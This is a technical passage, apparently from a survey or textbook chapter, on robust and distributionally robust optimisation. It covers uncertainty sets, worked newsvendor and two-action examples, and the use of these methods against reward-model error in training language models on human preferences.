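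Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show that updating each prior by Bayes' rule never overturns an earlier plan if the set of priors is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one prior's probabilities for the possible news with other priors' probabilities for the outcomes after each piece of news.

In the urn example, using a rectangular set means that the theory no longer explains the choice it was meant to explain. Under one prior in the original set, there are 60 yellow balls, so the friend will say "not yellow" with a probability of 1/3. Under another, there are no yellow balls and 60 black ones, so a ball that is not yellow has a 1/3 chance of being red. Combining them gives red a probability of 1/9, which would mean 10 red balls. Other combinations allow up to 90. A rectangular set has to include these possibilities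 even though the person knows that there are exactly 30 red balls. The bet on black or yellow now has a lowest average of $0, so the person prefers the bet on red or yellow from the start. The set also depends on what news the person expects, so a friend who gave different information would require a different set.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's urn experiment are mistakes. They argue that people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds because in ordinary life the person offering the bet may have rigged it, and then apply the habit to an experiment where nobody has. This explanation of the experiment is plausible, but it is a less persuasive argument against caution with a proxy reward, where the optimizer's curse makes the odds unfavourable without anyone rigging them.

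## Robust optimisation: uncertainty sets and their price

Maximin leads to sensible decisions only if the decision-maker lists sensible cases. Operations researchers turned this into two practical problems, which were to determine what sets of possible values a computer can handle and how much performance a solution loses in return for protection. They worked out most of the answers on linear programmes.

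A linear programme is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. A factory might choose quantities $x$ to minimise the cost $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, where each row of $A$ holds the amounts of one resource that the products use and $b$ holds the supplies. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, a textbook on the method, define an *uncertain linear programme* as the collection of all such problems whose data lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$:

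$$\Big\{\min_x\ \{c^\top x : Ax \le b\}\Big\}_{(c,A,b)\in\mathcal U}$$

They make three assumptions about what counts as solving it. The decision-maker fixes $x$ before learning the data, answers for the consequences only if the data lie in $\mathcal U$, and cannot tolerate a broken constraint for any data in $\mathcal U$. The best choice then solves

$$\min_{x,t}\ \{\,t : c^\top x \le t,\ Ax \le b \ \text{ for all } (c,A,b)\in\mathcal U\,\}$$

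where $t$ is the cost that the decision-maker can guarantee. Ben-Tal and colleagues call this problem the *robust counterpart*. For rewards the signs flip, and it becomes the maximin rule over a set of reward functions.

The robust counterpart repeats the constraints for every possible value of the data, and there are usually infinitely many such values. Most of the theory is about finding an ordinary problem, with finitely many constraints, that has the same solution.

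### From Soyster to the 1990s

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, described each activity in a plan by a set of possible resource requirements instead of a single list. A plan is feasible only if its total requirements stay within the available resources for every combination of requirements from those sets. If each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval, the robust counterpart is equivalent to another linear programme, with every coefficient at its worst value. This programme is easy to solve, but it guards against every estimate being wrong in the most harmful direction at once.

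Most of the modern theory dates from the late 1990s. In 1997 Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret applied worst-case reasoning to least squares, the standard way of fitting a model to data by making the error $\|Ax-b\|$ small. If the mistakes in $A$ and $b$ have a combined size of at most $\rho$, the largest possible error is

$$\|Ax-b\| + \rho\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$$

Guarding against bad data therefore amounts to penalising large values of $x$, which statisticians already did to stop models from fitting noise.

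Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) set out the robust counterpart for general convex problems. Their *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* then showed that a linear programme with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set has a counterpart that computers can solve efficiently. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), explains that the robust counterpart of an uncertain linear programme is another linear programme when linear inequalities bound the uncertainty set. When the set is an ellipsoid, the counterpart is a conic quadratic programme, whose constraints limit the lengths of vectors.

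Outside linear programming, the exact counterpart can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. With convex quadratic constraints, this can happen even when the uncertainty set is a box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then use an approximation that is slightly too cautious. For a box, any solution that the approximation rejects would stop being safe if the possible errors were $\pi/2$ times as large, or about 57% larger. Designers rarely know the size of their errors that precisely, so the extra caution matters little.

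### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Consider a single constraint $a^\top x \le b$ whose coefficients are uncertain. Let $\hat a_i$ be the estimate of coefficient $i$ and $s_i$ the scale of its error, such as a standard error, and write $a_i = \hat a_i + s_i z_i$. The numbers $z_i$ measure how wrong the estimates are, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal Z$ limits them. The constraint holds throughout the set exactly when

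$$\hat a^\top x + \max_{z\in\mathcal Z} \sum_i s_i x_i z_i \ \le\ b$$

The maximum is a safety margin added to the estimated constraint. Its formula depends on the shape of the set.

In a box, each $z_i$ can take any value between $-\Omega$ and $\Omega$, whatever the others are. The worst choice sets every $z_i$ to $\Omega$ with the same sign as $x_i$, so the margin is

$$\Omega\sum_i s_i|x_i|$$

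An ellipsoid limits the errors jointly, by $\sum_i z_i^2 \le \Omega^2$. One estimate can be wrong by $\Omega$ if the others are exact, but they cannot all be that wrong together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst $z$ is proportional to the vector of terms $s_i x_i$, and the margin is

$$\Omega\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2x_i^2}$$

If the errors are independent and the $s_i$ are standard errors, the square root is the standard error of $\hat a^\top x$. The robust value of a policy is then its estimated average reward minus $\Omega$ standard errors.

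Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim wanted the moderation of the ellipsoid without leaving linear programming. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), they kept each $z_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ and gave the errors a total *budget*, $\sum_i |z_i| \le \Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the worst case spends the budget on the $\Gamma$ largest values of $s_i|x_i|$, and the margin is their sum. To write this as a linear programme, note that for any $\lambda \ge 0$ the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values is at most

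$$\Gamma\lambda + \sum_i \max\{s_i|x_i| - \lambda,\ 0\}$$

and that the two are equal when $\lambda$ is the $\Gamma$-th largest value. The computer can therefore choose $\lambda$ along with $x$, using only linear constraints. This also works when some of the variables have to be whole numbers, as in scheduling or packing.

### Two actions and three answers

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. Action A has an estimated reward of 10 with a standard error of 4, and action B has an estimated reward of 9 with a standard error of 1. The designer uses a multiple of $\Omega = 1$. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, its estimated average reward is $9 + p$.

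Under the box, A could be worth as little as 6 and B as little as 8. The worst-case average is $6p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 2p$, so the designer puts everything on B and guarantees 8.

Under the ellipsoid, the worst-case average is

$$9 + p - \sqrt{16p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $17p - 1 = \sqrt{17p^2-2p+1}$. Squaring both sides gives $272p^2 = 32p$, so $p = 2/17$. The estimated average is then $9\tfrac{2}{17}$ and the square root is 1, so the guarantee is about 8.12. The mixture has the same standard error as B alone but a higher estimated reward.

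Under the budget set with $\Gamma = 1$, the margin is the larger of $4p$ and $1-p$. The worst-case average is highest where these are equal, at $p = 1/5$, and the guarantee is 8.4.

| Uncertainty set | Probability of A | Guaranteed average | Worst-case rewards of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 8 | 6 and 8 |
| Ellipsoid | 2/17 | 8.12 | 8.12 and 8.12 |
| Budget, $\Gamma = 1$ | 1/5 | 8.40 | 8.40 and 8.40 |

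The last column shows why the shape of the set decides whether the policy diversifies. The box has a corner where every reward is at its minimum, and this is the worst case for every policy. The designer is in effect maximising an ordinary average of two fixed rewards, 6 and 8, so the best policy always takes the better action. The ellipsoid and the budget set have no single point that is worst for every policy. If the policy relies on B alone, the worst case is that B is badly overestimated and A's estimate is exactly right. Moving some probability to A helps until both actions are equally good in the worst case. This is Wald's game against nature again, with a least favourable reward function in place of a least favourable prior.

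The guarantees rise down the table because the sets shrink. With these settings, the budget set lies inside the ellipsoid, which lies inside the box, so a designer who chooses a guarantee of 8.4 over one of 8 must rule out more possibilities. The guarantee covers only the average. Under the ellipsoid, the policy still takes A two times in seventeen, and A may be worth as little as 6.

The case for diversifying depends on the errors being separate. If they have a correlation of $c$, the standard error of the mixture is $\sqrt{16p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 8cp(1-p)}$, and the designer mixes only if $c$ is below 0.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard error is $4p + (1-p)$, the margin of the box. A reward model that overrates one long answer probably overrates other long answers too, so spreading probability among them offers little protection.

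### Optimal plans that fail

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested whether robust optimisation is worth the trouble when the data seem reliable. They used 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programmes for testing algorithms. Many of the coefficients in these problems are numbers like −8.598819, which presumably came from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated such coefficients as uncertain, but kept simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints fixed.

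Ben-Tal and colleagues' textbook reports a test in which 90 problems were solved as given and their uncertain coefficients were then changed by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the problems, the original optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In 6 of those 13 the violation exceeded 100%, and in one problem, PILOT4, it reached 210,000%.

One constraint of PILOT4, which the textbook prints in full, shows how such small errors can matter. At the optimal solution, its left-hand side has one positive term of about 104,958.3, whose coefficient is exactly 1, and seven negative terms that total about 104,934.9. The difference is 23.4, exactly the minimum that the constraint requires. If all seven uncertain coefficients are 0.1% too small in magnitude, the left-hand side falls by 104.9, or about 450% of that minimum. (The 2002 survey attributes the 450% to errors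 of 0.01%, but the correct figure is 0.1%.) Even with independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases it fell short by more than 150% of the minimum.

Optimisation creates part of this fragility. The solution to a linear programme normally lies at a corner of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with equality, so any error in the wrong direction violates them. Optimisation also favours plans that look good because of errors in the data, as with the optimizer's curse.

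Robust solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski obtained similar results with box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. Evidently these problems had other solutions that were almost as good and did not depend on large terms cancelling out. But a reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses can be much larger than 0.1%, so we can't use the 1% figure to estimate how much protection would worsen the objective there.

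### The probability behind the radius

$\Omega$ can be chosen to limit the probability of violating the true constraint. If the true coefficients vary around their estimates with independent normal errors, the ellipsoid's margin is $\Omega$ standard deviations of the constraint's left-hand side. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that a solution satisfying the robust counterpart then violates the true constraint with a probability of at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. This is about one in a million for $\Omega = 5.24$ and less than $10^{-20}$ for $\Omega = 9.6$. The same bound holds without normality if the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed $s_i$ in size.

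The ellipsoid has its largest advantage over the box when a constraint has many independent errors. Suppose a constraint has 10,000 terms, each wrong by up to 1. The box with $\Omega = 1$, which covers every possible error, requires a margin of 10,000. The ellipsoid with $\Omega = 5.24$ requires only 524, because independent errors mostly cancel. With 27 terms or fewer, the box has the smaller margin. A designer can get the benefit of both sets by using their intersection.

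A decision-maker who believes in these probabilities could also use them directly, by requiring the constraint to hold with a probability of, say, 99.9%. In stochastic optimisation, this is a chance constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues object that chance constraints are usually much harder to compute and that people rarely know the distribution, although the requirement can be extended to a whole family of distributions. They also doubt that a probability is always a satisfactory guarantee. Someone who plays the lottery every week for decades can rely on long-run frequencies, but someone saving for a pension can't, because they have only one.

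Their discussion of PILOT4 raises a more serious difficulty. The probability bound treats the truth as varying around the estimate, but statisticians usually know how estimates vary around the truth, and the difference matters a great deal after optimisation. In the earlier example, a hundred options are all worth 0. Suppose each is given a lower bound of its estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, so that each bound is correct 95% of the time. If someone picks the option with the highest lower bound, that bound will be too high 99.4% of the time.

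To protect against this selection, the set has to contain all the true values at once. For the hundred options, a box that gives 95% confidence in all the lower bounds together needs a multiple of about 3.28, while an ellipsoid that contains all the true values with 95% probability needs about 11.2. The ellipsoid is therefore much more conservative for a policy that always picks the same option. If the policy instead spreads its choices evenly over the hundred options, the ellipsoid's margin is only 1.1, against 3.28 for the box. A designer who takes a radius from the one-constraint formula and applies it to a policy chosen from noisy estimates can get much less protection than the formula implies.

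### What protection costs

The *price of robustness* is how much worse the robust solution performs than the ordinary one when both are evaluated on the estimated data. In the two-action example, the ordinary solution always takes A and has an estimated reward of 10. The price is 1 under the box, 0.88 under the ellipsoid and 0.8 under the budget set.

Bertsimas and Sim, who coined the term "price of robustness", illustrated it with a knapsack problem. The decision-maker chooses among 200 items to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000, and each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%. Ignoring the errors gives a value of 5,592, but a selection whose estimated weight equals the limit will be too heavy about half the time. The budget $\Gamma$ is the number of items whose weights can all reach their maximum at once.

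| $\Gamma$ | Bound on the probability of exceeding the limit | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.53% |

The last row is Soyster's solution, which protects against all 200 errors at once. Protecting against about 37 of them reduces the objective value by less than a third as much and leaves at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the limit. A budget this small is enough because the sum of $n$ independent errors typically grows with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. A simple version of Bertsimas and Sim's bound on the probability is $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$, and they use a tighter one for the table.

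These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. Suppose the same faulty scale weighed all 200 equally heavy items in a load, so that every weight is wrong by the same percentage, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and 10%. A budget of 36.8 leaves room for an error of only 1.84%, so the load exceeds the limit 41% of the time.

The performance lost to robustness also varies widely between problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings, choosing how strongly to amplify each. They wanted a response between 0.9 and 1 in near-vertical directions and as weak as possible at low angles. They then simulated small random errors in the amplification and recorded the strongest unwanted response in each of 100 trials.

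| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The two robust antennas have 3.6 and 6 times as much unwanted response as the ordinary one when manufacturing is perfect, but manufacturing errors of 0.1% make the ordinary antenna useless. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed both robust antennas for errors of that size, and the antennas also held up well against errors twenty times as large.

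In another of their examples, robustness sacrificed almost no performance. They designed an arm of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under a given load. A load only 1% as large, applied elsewhere, could make the ordinary design give 17 times as much as it did under the intended load. The robust arm was only 0.24% less stiff under the intended load. A designer has to solve both problems to know how much performance robustness sacrifices, but solving them also shows how much the ordinary solution depends on its data being right.

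### Is it too cautious?

Critics have called robust optimisation too cautious since Soyster's version, and for the box they are often right. The ellipsoid and the budget set are partly a response to this criticism. Ben-Tal and colleagues also argue that some caution is desirable. Engineers who design a railway bridge routinely make parts 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require, to allow for flaws in the model and rare conditions. In a robust method, they can get the same effect by enlarging the uncertainty set. In a chance constraint, by contrast, the probabilities must sum to one, so giving more weight to one danger means giving less to something else.

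Assuming that the decision-maker settles everything in advance also makes robust plans more cautious. Suppose a distributor supplies two towns that together need exactly 10 truckloads, but nobody knows how many each will need. If the distributor has to fix both deliveries now, the robust plan sends 10 truckloads to each town, because either might need all 10. Both towns cannot need 10 at once, but the plan covers that case because the robust counterpart takes the worst case of each constraint separately. If the distributor can buy stock now and send it out after the towns report their needs, 10 truckloads are enough.

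Aharon Ben-Tal and three colleagues developed this idea in *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs* (2004). They separate the decisions $x$ made before the data are known from the decisions $y$ made afterwards. For every possible value of the data, *some* $y$ must satisfy the constraints, but it no longer has to be the same $y$ each time. Finding the best response to every case is intractable in general, so they restrict $y$ to a linear rule, $y = y_0 + Y\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the uncertain data, and optimise the coefficients $y_0$ and $Y$ in advance. If the numbers that multiply $y$ in the constraints are certain, this is again an ordinary robust linear programme. The distributor's best plan has this form, since a town that needs $d$ truckloads gets $d$ and the other gets $10-d$. In other problems the best response is not linear, and the restriction loses some of the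 benefit.

Waiting helps the distributor because the uncertainty is in the constraints, but it does not improve the guarantee when only the rewards are uncertain. In the worst case under the ellipsoid, actions A and B are both worth 8.12, so a designer who could learn the true rewards before choosing would still be sure of only 8.12. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same is true of any bounded, convex uncertainty set as long as the policy can randomise. Learning the rewards could still help a lot. If A were really worth 12 and B 9, the informed designer would get 12, while the robust mixture would average 9.35. Maximin measures only the guaranteed reward, so a designer who used it to judge a plan to collect more human comparisons would conclude that the comparisons were worth nothing.

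## Distributionally robust optimisation: worst cases over probability distributions

Decision-makers often know more about an uncertain quantity than its range of possible values, but less than its exact probability distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation is meant for these cases. The designer specifies an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal P$, which contains every distribution that might be correct, and solves

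$$\max_x\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}\big[R(x,Z)\big]$$

where $R(x,Z)$ is the payoff of decision $x$ when the uncertain quantity is $Z$. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility with a set that the designer builds, usually from data.

### Scarf's stock-ordering problem

Researchers commonly trace distributionally robust optimisation to a 1958 article by the economist Herbert Scarf (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). In Scarf's problem, a shop buys units at cost $c$ and sells them at price $p$, and unsold units are worthless. The shop must order before it knows the demand $D$, and it knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $D$.

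An order of $q$ units misses $\max\{D-q,0\}$ sales, which equals half of $|D-q| + (D-q)$. The average of $|D-q|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(D-q)^2$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{D-q,0\}\big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big)$$

Unless the order is small, some distribution with the right mean and variance reaches this bound. The shop can therefore replace the missed sales with the bound and maximise profit by setting a derivative to zero. With $\eta = 1-c/p$, the result is Scarf's formula, which Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) restate in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*:

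$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

Suppose demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and each unit costs 2 and sells for 10. Then $\eta = 0.8$, and the shop orders $100 + 10 \times 0.6/0.4 = 115$ units. If the shop knew demand was normally distributed, it would order about 117.

In the worst distribution for an order of 115, demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which gives the right mean and variance. On average, the shop then sells 95 units and makes a profit of 720. *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* (Du, Han and Zuluaga, 2012) gives the general formula for this guaranteed profit and, following Scarf, splits it into two terms. In this example, they are the 800 that the shop would earn if demand were always 100 and a loss of 80 from not knowing the demand.

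Critics of the model object that real demand never takes just two values, and that the two values change with the order quantity. Das and colleagues quote one critique warning that the shop may be preparing for an unrealistic case and doing poorly in more likely ones. But an unrealistic worst case can still lead to a sensible decision. In this example, if demand is normal, ordering 115 units instead of 117 reduces the average profit of 744 by only about 0.2.

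When running out is very expensive, Scarf's order is much larger than the order for normal demand. At a cost of 0.10 per unit, his formula recommends 198 units, compared with 147 for normal demand. Das and colleagues explain the difference by showing that Scarf's order is also the best order when demand follows a version of Student's $t$ with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance even though the shop assumed a finite one. In their simulations, Scarf's order did better than the order tailored to a standard distribution once they mixed in even a small amount of heavy-tailed demand.

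The formula also shows maximin's status quo bias, because the shop orders nothing when the standard deviation of demand is too high. At a cost of 2 and a price of 10, this happens once the standard deviation exceeds 200. At exactly 200, demand could be 500 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the average revenue from any order up to 500 units would only just cover its cost.

### Sets defined by moments

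Shops estimate means and variances from data, so these are uncertain too. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for this. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the estimated mean and covariance matrix of a vector $Z$, the set contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E_Q\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma$$

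The left-hand condition confines the mean to an ellipsoid. The right-hand condition caps the average squared distance from $\hat\mu$ in every direction at $\gamma_2$ times its estimate. For the shop, $\gamma_1 = 0.01$ would allow a mean between 98 and 102. Delage and Ye showed how to choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

If the payoff is linear in $Z$, its expected value depends only on the mean of $Z$, and the worst case is the estimated payoff minus $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ standard deviations. Robust optimisation with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set gives the same result. The condition on the covariance matters for nonlinear payoffs such as the shop's, where sales stop rising once demand exceeds the order.

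Moment sets leave out most of the information in a large dataset. A normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 has the same mean and variance as Scarf's two-point distribution, so a set defined by these moments includes both, even though a few weeks of sales records would be enough to distinguish them.

### Sets defined by divergence

In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and four colleagues took a different approach, which was to start from a reference distribution $P$, usually the observed data with equal weight on each case, and include every distribution close to it. They measured closeness by a divergence of the form

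$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_P\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. With $\phi(t)=t\log t$ this is the KL divergence, and with $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ it is the *chi-squared divergence*, the variance of the ratio. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with a divergence of at most $\rho$, its radius. Unlike a moment set, it shrinks to the reference distribution as the radius goes to zero.

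The minimum over a KL set looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number. For any $\lambda>0$, let $P_\lambda$ be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability under $P$ by $e^{-R/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\frac{\mathbb E_Q[R]}{\lambda}+\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big]$$

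The left-hand side is never negative, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is at most $\rho$. Rearranging gives a lower bound on $\mathbb E_Q[R]$ for every $\lambda$, and the best of these bounds is exact:

$$\min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[R]\;=\;\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

The worst distribution is the $P_\lambda$ whose divergence from $P$ is exactly $\rho$, and it raises the probability of every bad outcome exponentially. If $\rho$ is too large for any $P_\lambda$ to reach, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the lowest reward. The ideal policy for training with a KL penalty has the same form but the opposite sign in the exponent, because it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\tau}$.

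The chi-squared set leads to a simpler formula. Write $W$ for the ratio $dQ/dP$, which averages 1 under $P$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ now be the mean and variance of the reward under $P$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_Q[R]=\mu+\mathbb E_P\big[(W-1)(R-\mu)\big]\ \ge\ \mu-\sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

The two sides are equal when $W = 1-\sqrt\rho\,(R-\mu)/\sigma$, as long as $W$ is never negative. The worst-case mean is then the ordinary mean minus $\sqrt\rho\,\sigma$.

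A reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. At a radius of 0.04, the worst-case mean is $-\sqrt{0.04\times9}=-0.6$. The worst distribution raises the probability of −9 from 0.10 to 0.16, which gives a mean of $0.84-1.44=-0.6$ and a divergence of $0.06^2/0.1+0.06^2/0.9=0.04$.

A KL set with the same radius is larger, allowing the bad outcome a probability of about 0.194, which lowers the mean to −0.94. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so a KL radius of 0.02 gives a mean of −0.65, much closer to the chi-squared result.

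The square-root formula fails when a reward has a rare high value. Reverse the signs, so that the reward is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. At a radius of 0.25 the formula gives −1.5, which is lower than any reward that can occur, because it assigns a negative probability to the 9. The formula that holds at any radius is

$$\min_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[R]=\sup_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_P\big[\max\{\eta-R,0\}^2\big]}\Big\}$$

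where $\eta$ is now a threshold. Rewards above the threshold drop out, so a rare jackpot no longer counts as a risk. This too takes only a search over one number.

The radius can represent doubt about having too few cases or about whether the population will change. If the designer worries only about having too few cases, a radius of $4/n$ for $n$ cases subtracts two standard errors from the mean. The radius of 0.04 in the example corresponds to a hundred cases, and more cases would allow a smaller one. If the designer expects the population to change, the radius has to reflect the size of that change, and more data from the old population don't reduce it.

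### Outcomes that the data never show

A divergence set can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability under the reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a well-known shortcoming of divergences such as KL. In the example above, a sample of twenty independent draws has a 12% chance of containing no −9. A KL set centred on such a sample has a worst-case mean of 1, however large its radius.

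Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that for a continuous quantity, a KL set around a sample contains the true distribution with probability zero. Every distribution in the set puts positive probability on each exact value observed, while a continuous distribution puts none there. The chi-squared lower bound can still be statistically valid for a single decision, but that is because it subtracts standard errors, not because the set contains the true distribution.

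Their alternative uses the Wasserstein distance. If we picture a distribution as a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, counting the amount moved times the distance. Formally,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')\big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between outcomes and $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions with $Z$ distributed as $P$ and $Z'$ as $Q$. A Wasserstein set around the data includes distributions that move observed cases to places where nothing has occurred yet.

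Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case mean of a loss over a set of radius $r$ is the ordinary mean plus $rL$ if the loss is convex, is defined on the whole space and never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance. For example, if a linear loss rises by 2 per unit and the radius is 0.3, the worst-case mean is 0.6 above the ordinary mean. Moving every case by 0.3 produces this increase, as does moving one case in a thousand by 300.

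Limiting how far each case can move removes the extreme shifts. The designer then replaces each case with the worst one within distance $r$ and averages as usual. Kuhn and colleagues show that this is exactly *adversarial training*, which machine-learning researchers use to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius at which the set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. The resulting guarantee covers whichever decision the optimiser picks, so it avoids the selection problem of separate confidence bounds. They also show that convex optimisation can find the worst case for many losses, whereas earlier methods needed a slow global search that was not guaranteed to succeed.

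However, the guarantee needs many samples in high dimensions. For data with $m > 2$ dimensions, the radius it requires shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$, so with ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many samples. Numerical representations of text have hundreds of dimensions or more, so in practice designers tune the radius instead of deriving it. They also need a distance that reflects quality. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign are close by most measures of text, but their true rewards may differ greatly.

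### Prompts, labels and rewards

At least three things can be ambiguous when training a language model on human preferences. One is the distribution of *prompts*, because users may ask different questions from those in training. Another is the *preference labels*, because annotators make mistakes or differ from the eventual users. The third is the *reward*, because the reward model may be wrong about a response even when the prompts and annotators are representative.

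Optimising for the worst-case mix of prompts doesn't protect against a wrong reward. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every long answer. A policy that writes long answers scores 3 on coding prompts and 2.5 on medical ones, but its true values are 1 and 0.5. A policy that writes short answers scores 2 on both, which is also its true value. The long answers score higher under any mix of prompts, so the robust method picks them. The method only guards against prompts where a policy scores low, so it can't correct an error that raises the policy's score on every prompt.

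Reweighting the labels helps only if some labels contain the missing information. If a tenth of the annotators marked down padded answers, optimising for the worst-case weighting of the comparisons can give their votes more weight, but if none did, every reweighting leads to the same preference for length.

Conversely, protecting against a wrong reward does not protect against a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy earns a true reward of 2 on 99% of prompts and −10 on the rest, for an average of 1.88. With the mix of prompts fixed, the worst-case average over an uncertainty set of reward functions close to the true one is slightly below 1.88. If the rare prompts grow to 20% of the mix after deployment, the true average falls to −0.4.

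Published methods differ in which of these they cover. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein sets around the distribution of preference data, so that a policy also suits people unlike the original annotators. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) keeps the same prompt distribution for training and deployment and treats the reward as ambiguous.

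Wang and colleagues start from a Wasserstein set of distributions over reward functions, since different users may value the same response differently. But a policy's expected reward depends on such a distribution only through its mean. They prove that the set therefore reduces to all reward functions $s$ with

$$\|s(x)-\hat r(x)\|_p\le\delta\qquad\text{for every prompt } x$$

where $\hat r(x)$ lists the proxy rewards of all responses to $x$. This is an ordinary uncertainty set, so for expected reward the extra layer of probability changes nothing. They then use the set to limit regret instead of guaranteeing a minimum reward.

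Over-optimisation overlaps with distribution shift, and Sahu and Wells treat them as the same problem, but over-optimisation doesn't require any change in the users. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's preferences never changed, and the gold score fell because the policy had changed. An ambiguity set centred on the original comparisons covers this shift only if it includes the responses that the policy will later produce, and a KL or chi-squared set can't include responses absent from the data.

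### When robust classifiers were not robust

Researchers tried distributionally robust training on classifiers before applying it to language models, often with disappointing results. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that this method can return the same classifier as ordinary training when the uncertainty set is defined by a divergence.

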